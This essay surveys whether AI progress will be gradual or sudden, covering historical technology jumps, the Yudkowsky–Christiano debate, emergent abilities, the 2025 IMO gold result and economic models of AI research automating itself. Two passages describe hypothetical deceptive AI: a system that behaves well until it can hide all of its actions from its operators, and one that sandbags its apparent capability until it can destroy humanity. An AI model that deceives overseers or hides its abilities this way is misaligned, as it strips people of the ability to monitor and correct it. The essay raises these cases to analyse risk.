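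These base rates depend on which past events you think AI resembles. This reference-class problem has run through the debate since at least 2008. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a debate that year in which Hanson compared AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions, when many people added inventions over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky, his opponent, has compared AI to a nuclear pile, which goes from almost inert to extremely reactive as you add a little more fuel. As Grace notes, this analogy is unrelated to the 7,000-year jump in explosive power, although people often confuse the two.

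Even Hanson's choice doesn't settle the matter. The earlier of Kokotajlo's two exceptions, which coincides with the beginning of farming, was abrupt compared with everything before it but too slow for anyone alive at the time to have noticed.

The same problem appears inside AI Impacts' collection. The group sorted its trends by what they measured, and the share with a jump of at least ten years varied enormously:

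| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump |
|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 4 |
| How well a product does its main job | 6 | 2 |
| Anything else | 8 | 1 |

We should expect a jump at some point in the history of AI capability if it is like the size of a ship, but probably not if it is more like how well a product does its main job. The product group still had two jumps, including Eli Whitney's cotton gin, which was equal to 10 to 25 years of progress. The difference between the groups fits the idea that progress is smoother on the measures people care about most, but the groups are small. Some of the product trends, such as the heights of buildings, also cover thousands of years, so they had more time to jump.

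The likelihood of a jump also depends on whether AI is one technology or a whole field. In a broad field like robotics, at least one technology is likely to jump eventually, but most such jumps won't matter much outside the field. An AI system that suddenly became better at diagnosing cancer would be welcome and fairly harmless, but a sudden gain in predicting what governments will do could shift power between them.

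Sempere's forecast depends heavily on whether AI is treated as a typical technology. His figures for technology in general imply a chance of about 3% that a given technology will have a large, robust jump in the next thirty years. For AI, he raised the chance that it ever jumps from 10% to 30%, and the yearly chance of a jump, if it does, from 1% to 2%, which gives a thirty-year chance of about 14%. He said he hadn't made these adjustments in a principled way. A principled adjustment would need a specific reason to expect a jump in AI, such as a threshold like the one that kept aeroplanes from setting Atlantic crossing records until 1919.

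## The case for a sudden jump

Large jumps are rare in the history of technology, so anyone who expects one in AI needs to explain why AI is different. Most of the proposed explanations rely on the idea that smooth progress on one measure can cause a jump on another. The idea's best-known defender, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its best-known critic, Paul Christiano, argued about it for several hours in an online chat in September 2021.

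Christiano expects that before anyone builds a very powerful AI system, someone will build and use a slightly worse one. His reason is mainly economic. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train a system that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone would have had good reason to raise half as much, train a weaker system that could still transform the world, and make enormous profits for six months.

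Yudkowsky agrees that there will be a slightly worse system first, but doubts that its effects will be only slightly smaller. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical but had no practical use. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He also imagines an AI system that wants to act against its operators. It behaves well while it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, because it expects them to catch it, but it has no reason to wait once it can hide everything. A slight improvement in its ability to hide therefore reverses its behaviour.

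Christiano asked Yudkowsky to name a measure that would jump. Christiano was willing to predict gradual progress in revenue, in the jobs AI does, and on any existing benchmark. Yudkowsky answered that regulation would keep most of the effects out of the economic data. He said that designing a vaccine can take a day, and that most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. Similarly, he argued, AI might destroy the world before regulators had approved self-driving cars.

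The two views are hard to tell apart because Yudkowsky also expects the economy to look fairly normal until very late. But Christiano pointed out that if a prototype can end the world without warning, other prototypes should sometimes go from worthless to hugely profitable without warning, at least in lightly regulated businesses such as software.

### A missing insight

The simplest argument for a jump is that general intelligence depends on one or a few ideas, that nobody has found them yet, and that a system built on them will be far better than anything before it.

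AI Impacts gives some reasons to believe the first premise. For example, evolution produced human intelligence fairly quickly, and many other intellectual tasks might require little beyond the mental steps needed for Go. It replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. The argument needs evidence that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps.

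The second premise may also be false. If deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is already the key idea, then researchers found it without getting AGI, and most of the remaining work is to add computing power and make adjustments.

On the third premise, Christiano accepts that a single project can go from failing to working after one fix. He thinks this rarely happens to the best systems, because their developers have already made the easy improvements. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Christiano thought it had helped significantly, but much less than making models larger had. He admitted that he had only one good graph in mind as evidence.

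A commenter on Christiano's 2018 essay suggested how one idea could produce a very large gain. Some methods take about n² steps to solve a problem of size n, while better ones take only about n log n. For a million items, that is a trillion steps compared with about 20 million, so the better method is about 50,000 times as fast. Christiano said he knew of no such improvement with a large economic effect, and that a single example would change his view a bit. The commenter conceded that problems many people care about probably see an improvement like this at most twice.

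An insight is also more likely to stay missing if few people are looking in the right place. Yudkowsky argues that heavy investment in a field doesn't guarantee that many will be. The Wright brothers built the aeroplane, although the world spent far more on transport research than they did. Christiano replied that AGI will come from much the same technology that companies already sell. In 2021 he put spending on AI research at very roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions before AI became extremely powerful. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if spending went from $100 billion in total to $1 trillion in a single year.

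### A threshold of generality

Yudkowsky also thinks there is a threshold beyond which a system can learn almost anything. Evolution selected our ancestors for tasks such as chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same mental abilities were later enough to build nuclear power stations.

Christiano replies that if generality is so useful, developers will give up speed or spend more to get it early, so the first general systems will be weak. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but not sufficient. For Christiano to be right, a system must be general enough to double the world economy in four years, and nobody can build something far more powerful in that time. But someone might give the weak system a hundred times as much computing power. The system also might not be weak at everything. The first humans to think in general terms couldn't write software or reach superhuman strength at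 Go after a day of practice, but an AI system might do both.

So far, AI has become general by degrees. In 2021 Yudkowsky called GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, general in a "weirdly shallow" way. Language models have since become useful for a wide range of work but are still poor at some tasks, including chess. This pattern fits Christiano's view better. Yudkowsky could answer that the real threshold is still ahead. He said in 2021 that ten more years of important AI without AGI would surprise him only mildly. He may be right, but if his theory allows for both outcomes, neither is much evidence for it.

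### Humans and chimpanzees

Our own species is the best evidence that such thresholds exist. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts about seven million years between chimpanzees and humans, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. In the same proportion, AI would take only about one of the 67 years from the beginning of AI research to 2022 to go from chimpanzee level to human level. The essay calls this comparison very forced. The number of neurons increases about fourfold from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and again from chimpanzee to human, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

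Christiano replies that evolution did not select chimpanzees for skill with technology. A small change could have made them much better at it, but there was little selection pressure for that change. AI companies, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, so they will look for such changes and make them early. The essay compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department. When it opens one, sales jump from almost nothing to millions, but only because the company had neglected something obvious.

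Yudkowsky answers that a fairly small genetic change still gave humans a very wide range of abilities. So a small design change can have this effect, whatever evolution was selecting for, and AI developers could come across one.

A commenter on *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* argues that the question is then whether developers will overlook changes that are both simple and powerful. They have overlooked at least one. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that adding the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic problems raised a version of GPT-3 from 18% correct to 79% on one set of problems. This was a real overhang, meaning an ability that was available before anyone used it. But the test was narrow, and researchers found the ability within about two years of the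 original GPT-3's release, rather than the seven million years in the chimp comparison.

AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets each generation build on what others have learned. If so, we can infer little from the comparison about what a single, slightly better AI system could do. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's reply, reports that its author now finds a very fast takeoff only slightly more likely, which seems about right for an argument based on one case.

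### Unused computing

A new method could cause a larger jump if there were already enough computing power to use it on a huge scale. Yudkowsky imagines someone assembling the parts of a working artificial mind, then making it a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips.

Copying could have a similar effect, because training a system takes far more computing than running it. Suppose a company trains a system on 10,000 chips and each copy needs ten chips to run. On the day training ends, those chips can run 1,000 copies. If each copy can do a skilled person's work, the company gains the equivalent of 1,000 skilled workers that day.

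AI Impacts points out that nearly all software is expensive to write and cheap to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but it replaces a slightly worse audio player on each of them. Likewise, the 1,000 copies would replace 1,000 or so copies of the previous system, so copying can magnify a jump but not cause one. AI Impacts also argues that if adding computing power to make a system larger brings outsized gains, developers should already be using a lot of it when they reach any given level of ability.

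Hippke found that Stockfish 8 could have matched Kasparov on a 1994 desktop computer, so chess had a large overhang of unused computing power. Nobody could exploit it at the time because programmers needed another two decades of small improvements to develop Stockfish 8. Unused computing power therefore leads to a jump only if the method that exploits it arrives nearly complete, which means the overhang argument still depends on the missing insight.

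A jump could also happen if one developer suddenly spent far more than anyone had before. AI Impacts left jumps in hardware for a later section of its review, so its list is incomplete on this point.

### Thresholds outside the system

AI Impacts' review lists eleven arguments for a jump. Five are versions of the arguments above, and a sixth relies on AI systems speeding up AI research. The other five mostly concern how a system compares with the rest of the world.

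Better boats, for example, may make no difference to trade until one can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that people pay for large gains in advance. If a gun that fires at 500 metres per second is worth a hundred times as much as a slightly slower one, manufacturers will spend up to about a hundred times as much to make it. Bullet speed may then jump without a jump in the value people get for their money. This assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone knows this for AI.

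A related argument is that overtaking people is itself a threshold. The reply is that people differ widely in skill and machines overtake them at different times in different tasks, as they did in chess and farming. Another argument is that a machine able to replace a person at a whole job will already be superhuman at parts of it. By the time cars are safe enough to drive themselves, for example, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly. AI Impacts replies that people can usually use the superhuman parts before the whole job is automated, as drivers already do when they let computers plan their routes. This doesn't work for every skill, since a computer can't give a human driver its reaction speed.

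Another argument is that new technologies sometimes start with a high value on some measure. The first aeroplane was 40 feet wide, and no narrower ones came before it. AI Impacts answers that measures people care about usually have a history that predates the new technology. If AGI suddenly transformed the economy, for instance, older measures such as the ability to turn resources into profit would jump too. The last argument is that AlphaZero was a jump, at least in playing several games with one system. AI Impacts hadn't investigated this, but thought that one case would be weak evidence about AI in general.

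AI Impacts found none of the eleven arguments convincing, though it considers the question open. It published the review in February 2018 and last updated it on 26 May 2020, two days before OpenAI described GPT-3.

### Emergent abilities

GPT-3 became a new example for people who expect jumps. Matthew Barnett, a commenter on *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, noted that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in predicting text. The writer Gwern replied that the trend did not indicate what the models would be able to do. He wrote that a model at 0.95 on one measure of prediction error was a toy and one at 0.90 was largely useless, but one at 0.80 was useful, and that nobody could have known this beforehand.

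In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it but small ones don't, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 trained with fewer than about 2 × 10^22 calculations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as many calculations to improve.

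In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. When one wrong digit makes the whole answer to a sum count as wrong, steady improvement on each digit can look like a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit in arithmetic, its progress looked smooth. They also produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing an all-or-nothing score.

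This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who needs a sum done wants the right answer, not one with four correct digits out of five. Partial credit gives a useful warning only if people track it in advance and know at what score the model will become useful. Yudkowsky complained that they usually don't know that score.

Some jumps also remain when researchers change the scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level. This held even with scores that reward gradual improvement.

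A jump of this kind may still be predictable. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability appeared earlier. This let them predict whether it would emerge in ordinary models trained with up to four times as much computing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used for training grows fivefold each year, so the method would give about ten months of warning. The method works only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

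### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one disagreement that events could settle. In November 2021 they compared their estimates of the chance that an AI system would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six difficult problems for high-school students. A few months later, Christiano set out the terms of a bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

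| At any IMO from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system wins gold | 8% | 16% | Yes, in 2025 |
| An AI system solves the hardest problem | 4% | no forecast | No |

The system had to exist before the contest and keep to the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition for AI. The Grand Challenge also required developers to release their system publicly beforehand, but Yudkowsky rejected this rule because it could disqualify a capable system. He had also spoken of the ability existing "by end of 2025", which would have allowed a few more months after the last contest. According to a clarification on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano's 8% was for a system built before the contest.

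"Hardest" meant problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 counted instead. The second exception applied in 2024, when Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard, though they took up to three days on some problems. They solved problem 6, but the forecast depended on problem 3, which they failed to solve.

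In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for gold. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that the IMO certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model without entering. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), says the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access. Christiano confirmed that the condition for gold had been met. Neither model solved problem 6, the hardest under his rule.

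Yudkowsky had given a 16% probability to an AI system winning gold, and Christiano 8%, so the result is log2(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit of evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, if this were the only evidence and the forecasts followed directly from their theories. If no AI system had won gold, that would have been only log2(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits of evidence for Christiano's view.

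But the forecasts did not follow directly from the theories. Christiano wrote beforehand that he was mostly testing his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Automated theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate and had attracted little investment, so it was a poor test of whether progress is smooth in crowded fields. The prediction market soon reached 58%, and then one trader bet it down to 40%, so people with no particular theory of takeoff also gave gold a much higher chance than Yudkowsky did.

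Even so, Christiano said that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. It would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. For these numbers to be consistent, a failure to win gold should have lowered his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to about 28%.

The result surprised people. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) notes that prediction markets had implied gold was unlikely that year, and that the models were general-purpose language models rather than specialised systems like those of 2024. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei, who worked on OpenAI's model, says he thought gold in 2025 was "really unlikely" when he joined the company.

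However, AI can reach a milestone earlier than expected without a sudden jump. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, the same models might have missed gold. AI also reached silver in 2024 before reaching gold in 2025, so a slightly worse version did come first. The gold medal is good evidence that Christiano's timeline for mathematics was too long, but weak evidence about whether progress is sudden.

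### Jumps that only outsiders see

Smooth progress can also look sudden to people who don't see all of it. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. He said he was comparing it with earlier products, not with prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly, in steps whose size would depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release a model.

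Suppose a company's models improve at a constant rate and it releases each one three months after finishing it. Outsiders see the same steady progress as the company, three months late. If the company then releases nothing for a year, outsiders see no progress for that year, followed by a year's progress in one day. AI Impacts' method subtracts the time that has passed, so this doesn't count as a jump. If the company also releases its newest model without the usual delay, the jump is three months of progress. Secrecy can hide a larger jump or an acceleration, but when progress is steady, it can't create a jump longer than the usual delay.

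But a year without releases would deprive outsiders of the main benefit people hope for from gradual progress, which is practice with the intermediate models. Christiano's argument requires slightly worse systems to be in use, not just to exist in a laboratory. His economic reasoning suggests a limit on secrecy, since a company that holds back a useful model gives up the income from it. A company might accept that loss, though, if it feared helping its rivals or if the model was more valuable for its own research than as a product.

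Regulation can have the same effect as secrecy if a capable system waits years for approval and then comes into use all at once. Christiano thought a hard takeoff was very likely if people were long unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly began.

A deceptive AI system could make gradual progress look sudden even to its developers. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical system whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best plan is to spend a year appearing less capable than it is. Its real ability would follow a smooth exponential curve, but its developers would see slow progress until it no longer needed to pretend.

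## What happens when AI improves AI

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI progress could become explosive. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. People now call the process recursive self-improvement, and many use the term even when AI does only part of the research.

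Whether there is an explosion depends on how much better each machine is than the last and how long it takes to build, and Good didn't specify either. If each machine improved on the last by half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain. If each took twice as long to build as the last, progress would continue forever but keep slowing down. People have looked to chess for evidence about both quantities.

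### Felten's reply from chess

Felten responded to Good in the second of his 2018 posts for CITP. He first pointed out that exponential growth need not be explosive. A savings account that pays 1% interest grows exponentially, but it doesn't make anyone suddenly rich. Computing power grew by about 60% a year for decades, roughly ten-billion-fold in all, and in his view this did not change the nature of human existence.

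He then applied the chess record to machine design. Each tenfold increase in a chess program's computing adds about the same number of Elo points. Suppose, similarly, that making a machine ten times as intelligent adds only a fixed amount to its skill at designing other machines. If I is the machine's intelligence, then

dI/dt = k log I

and after a long time T, intelligence grows like T log T. Between T = 10 and T = 100 it would rise 20-fold, compared with tenfold for a straight line. Felten thought it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like these, though he said nobody could know for sure.

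His result depends on measuring chess skill in Elo. He didn't repeat the calculation in ExpElo, but it is short. In Thompson and colleagues' data, ten times the computing multiplies ExpElo by about 4. Output then rises as the 0.6 power of computing, and the same feedback loop becomes

dI/dt = kI^0.6

which makes intelligence grow as about t^2.5. Between t = 10 and t = 100, it would rise more than 300-fold instead of 20-fold. That is much faster, but still slower than any exponential in the long run.

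Even this result depends on ExpElo's convention that 400 rating points are a factor of 10. With a factor of 100, the exponent would double to 1.2, and intelligence would become infinite at a finite date. The same chess games can therefore give either nearly linear growth or a singularity. We can't use them to choose between the two, because chess results don't measure how much faster a better designer would improve the next machine.

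Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had already listed the record of chess programs as evidence on "returns on cognitive reinvestment". He proposed that each side write down the curve it expects for these returns and say which historical observations would refute it. Felten's equation is one such curve, but researchers can test it against chess only after they choose a scale.

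The philosopher David Thorstad argues more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that the case for an intelligence explosion depends on implausible assumptions about growth, partly because good ideas become harder to find. To see how much this matters, we need a model that includes both how hard ideas are to find and how many researchers are looking for them.

### More researchers, harder ideas

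Most recent work starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version that Ord discusses,

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ measures crowding. When many people work at the same time, they duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. When β is above 0, doubling A less than doubles the rate of progress, so technology can't keep growing exponentially if the number of researchers is fixed. Jones argued that technology grew exponentially for so long because the number of people also grew.

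AI could make the number of researchers grow much faster. Suppose AI systems do all the research, and let A be their efficiency, meaning how much research labour they supply per unit of computing. If C is the amount of computing, the total supply of labour is L = CA. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

If computing stays fixed, this is the growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, meaning that the benefit of additional researchers outweighs the growing difficulty of the research. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 and growth is singular. With β = 0.9 instead, r is 0.8 and efficiency grows as the fifth power of time.

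So Thorstad is right that progress slows as ideas get harder to find, but this prevents an explosion only if the difficulty rises quickly enough. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AGI writes one research paper a month, and after two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same computers can run two AGIs. The table shows what happens if each later doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before, and what happens if it takes only one and a half times as many.

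| Doubling | AGIs at work | Papers, if they triple | Months | Papers, if they rise by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Research gets harder in both cases. If the number of papers needed triples from one doubling to the next, each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. If it rises by only half, each takes 25% less time. If it exactly doubles, each takes the same time, and growth is steadily exponential. The intervals in the last column, continued forever, add up to eight months.

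In this model, AI researchers become cheaper to run but not more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

Growth that is faster than exponential doesn't always reach infinity at a finite date. Ord gives a condition for when it does. Suppose dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is always positive. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

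t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the total time is finite, A reaches infinity once that time has passed. The total is 1 if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, but it is infinite if f(A) = A, which gives ordinary exponential growth.

The total is also infinite if f(A) = A log A, so A never reaches infinity. Starting from about 2.7, A would be 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. Ord thinks growth like this could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and they learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution was proportional to log A.

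But a small change in the equation can restore the singularity. If f(A) = A(log A)², for example, the total time is finite. No test of AI research is precise enough to distinguish these equations. Ord considered A log A little more than a curiosity until he accounted for how long each improvement takes.

### The time round the loop

In the equations above, every improvement immediately speeds up the next. In practice, developers usually have to build and test a system before it can help develop its successor. The time each such cycle takes is called the generation time.

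If the generation time never falls below some fixed length, there can be no singularity, however large each improvement is, because only a finite number of finite improvements can happen in a finite time. Under dA/dt = A², for example, A starts at 1 and reaches infinity after one unit of time. If improvements arrive only once per unit of time, A still grows extremely fast but stays finite, going from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passing 3 million at the fifth step.

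Ord shows that a singularity in this stepwise model requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and the gains to add up without limit. The gains need not grow from one generation to the next. Adding 1 to A in every generation is enough if each generation takes half as long as the one before.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a loop in 1985. If AI did the research behind faster computers, each doubling of computer speed would also double the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling would take half as long. In Ord's account of the idea, the first doubling takes two years and the singularity comes after four, because two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years.

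The last column of the table shows what happens if no doubling can take less than a month.

| Doublings completed | Speed compared with the start | Months, with no minimum | Months, with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 8 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 34.9 | 34.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 35.4 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 35.96 | 39.9 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 35.99997 | 49.9 |

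With the minimum doubling time, growth becomes exponential again after the fifth doubling, but speed still doubles every month. It reaches a million times its starting level only 14 months later than it would without the minimum. With a six-month minimum, reaching that speed would take more than 11 years. The length of the minimum therefore matters much more to anyone who has to prepare than whether the growth is technically singular.

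Different kinds of improvement have very different generation times. Ord gives a range from seconds, for small changes to the software around a model, to decades, for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. Training a new model from scratch can take months. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if the rest of the system stays the same.

Eth and Davidson think developers could shorten training too. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could use part of the gain to train a model three times as fast and the rest to make it larger. They conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. Both views can be right, as the table shows, because growth can be explosive for a long time before training time reaches its minimum.

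Ord's own picture has four phases. Progress starts as an exponential at the pace of human researchers, then accelerates as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress is exponential again, but much faster. Eventually it flattens as AI approaches some limit. He suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for training.

### Estimating the return on research

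To predict whether the loop would accelerate, researchers mostly estimate the return on research, λ/β, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. The return is above 1 whenever r is, but the two numbers differ. For example, if λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the return is 1.4 and r is 1.2.

Before AI does any of the research, researchers can estimate the return by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. The table combines estimates from Eth and Davidson with two listed in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

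| Field | Return on research | Range, where given |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Learning by trial and error | 1.6 | |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Solving logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | |

Chess has the lowest return, and the only one below 1. This result is more useful than Felten's because it concerns the efficiency of chess software, which avoids the choice between Elo and ExpElo. If AI research had the same return and no crowding, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and the tenth doubling would take 3.6 times as long as the first. But the range for chess includes 1, and most of the other fields are more like modern AI research than chess is.

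Eth and Davidson first put the return for AI software as a whole at about 1 to 4. This was higher than the estimates from the data because developers also improve models after the main training, and because new abilities can be worth more than cheaper versions of old ones. They judged, without measuring, that each of these might double the return. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 because past progress came while computing was growing, and their scenario keeps it fixed. They concluded that an explosion was "at least decently likely" if AI automated all AI research.

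A return below 1 could still bring a burst of rapid progress. Suppose the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes a month. With a return of 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency would rise about 30-fold in under a year. With a return of 3, those four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

Tadepalli objects to treating research as a single quantity of labour. Under that assumption, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks and asks how quickly AI becomes able to do more of them, which he calls capability, and how quickly it becomes cheaper at those it can already do, which he calls efficiency.

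In his model, an explosion requires fast progress both in how many tasks AI can do and in how efficiently it does them. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, making AI infinitely fast at everything else would make research at most ten times as fast. And if AI learned to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, a company would have to spread the same computers over more work.

His central estimates are above 1 for both. He takes efficiency to grow about 2.5-fold a year and the number of researchers 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability he gets 3.45, using the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. That estimate relies on the strong assumption that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He also assumes that real research has the same mix of long and short tasks as a set of 96 test tasks.

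Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the plausible range of each quantity. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1 and an explosion followed. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. He warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from past AI development.

The largest source of uncertainty was how fast efficiency grew. No explosions occurred in the fifth of simulations where it grew slowest, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth had one.

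### How much each new model would have to help

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a better model would have to speed up research for progress to keep accelerating by itself. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

They assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so the return on research is 1. Past models gained about 6.5 points on the index each time training computing grew by a factor of 2.7. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing, each extra point must raise research productivity by at least

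1/6.5 ≈ 15%

They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is about 9% a point, which is below the threshold. It would have taken roughly a tenfold gain to reach the threshold.

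Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the benefit per point has probably been rising, so the most recent points could be worth more than 15% each.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still triple, the return on research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below their 9% estimate. Changing this input therefore reverses the conclusion, and the same input causes most of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's simulations.

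Two of the researchers who wrote the paper call its calculation "very loose" in a note for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Computing as a bottleneck

All these estimates come from a period when AI companies were rapidly adding computing power, which they need for experiments as well as for the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A million AIs doing research might produce far more ideas than a company has the chips to test.

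*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. In the paper's main model they can do so easily, and AI could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips. But experiments on the most advanced AI models need more computing as those models grow. When the paper accounts for this, researchers can hardly replace computing at all, so adding researchers without more computing would help little. The data on research computing and wages were too limited to settle which model is right.

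Eth and Davidson think AI researchers would find ways around the shortage of computing power. More efficient software would let them run more experiments on the same chips. They could also plan experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early, and work on improvements that need little training. Developers can sometimes learn about large models from small ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

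These replies are strongest if small experiments are informative. If an important experiment needs a tenth of the company's computing power, the company can run only ten at a time, however efficient its software becomes.

Some evidence suggests that size does matter. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which better algorithms raised training efficiency by a factor of 2.5 a year for the largest models, but only 1.5 for small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computing used for training. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further has no effect until the company gets more computing.

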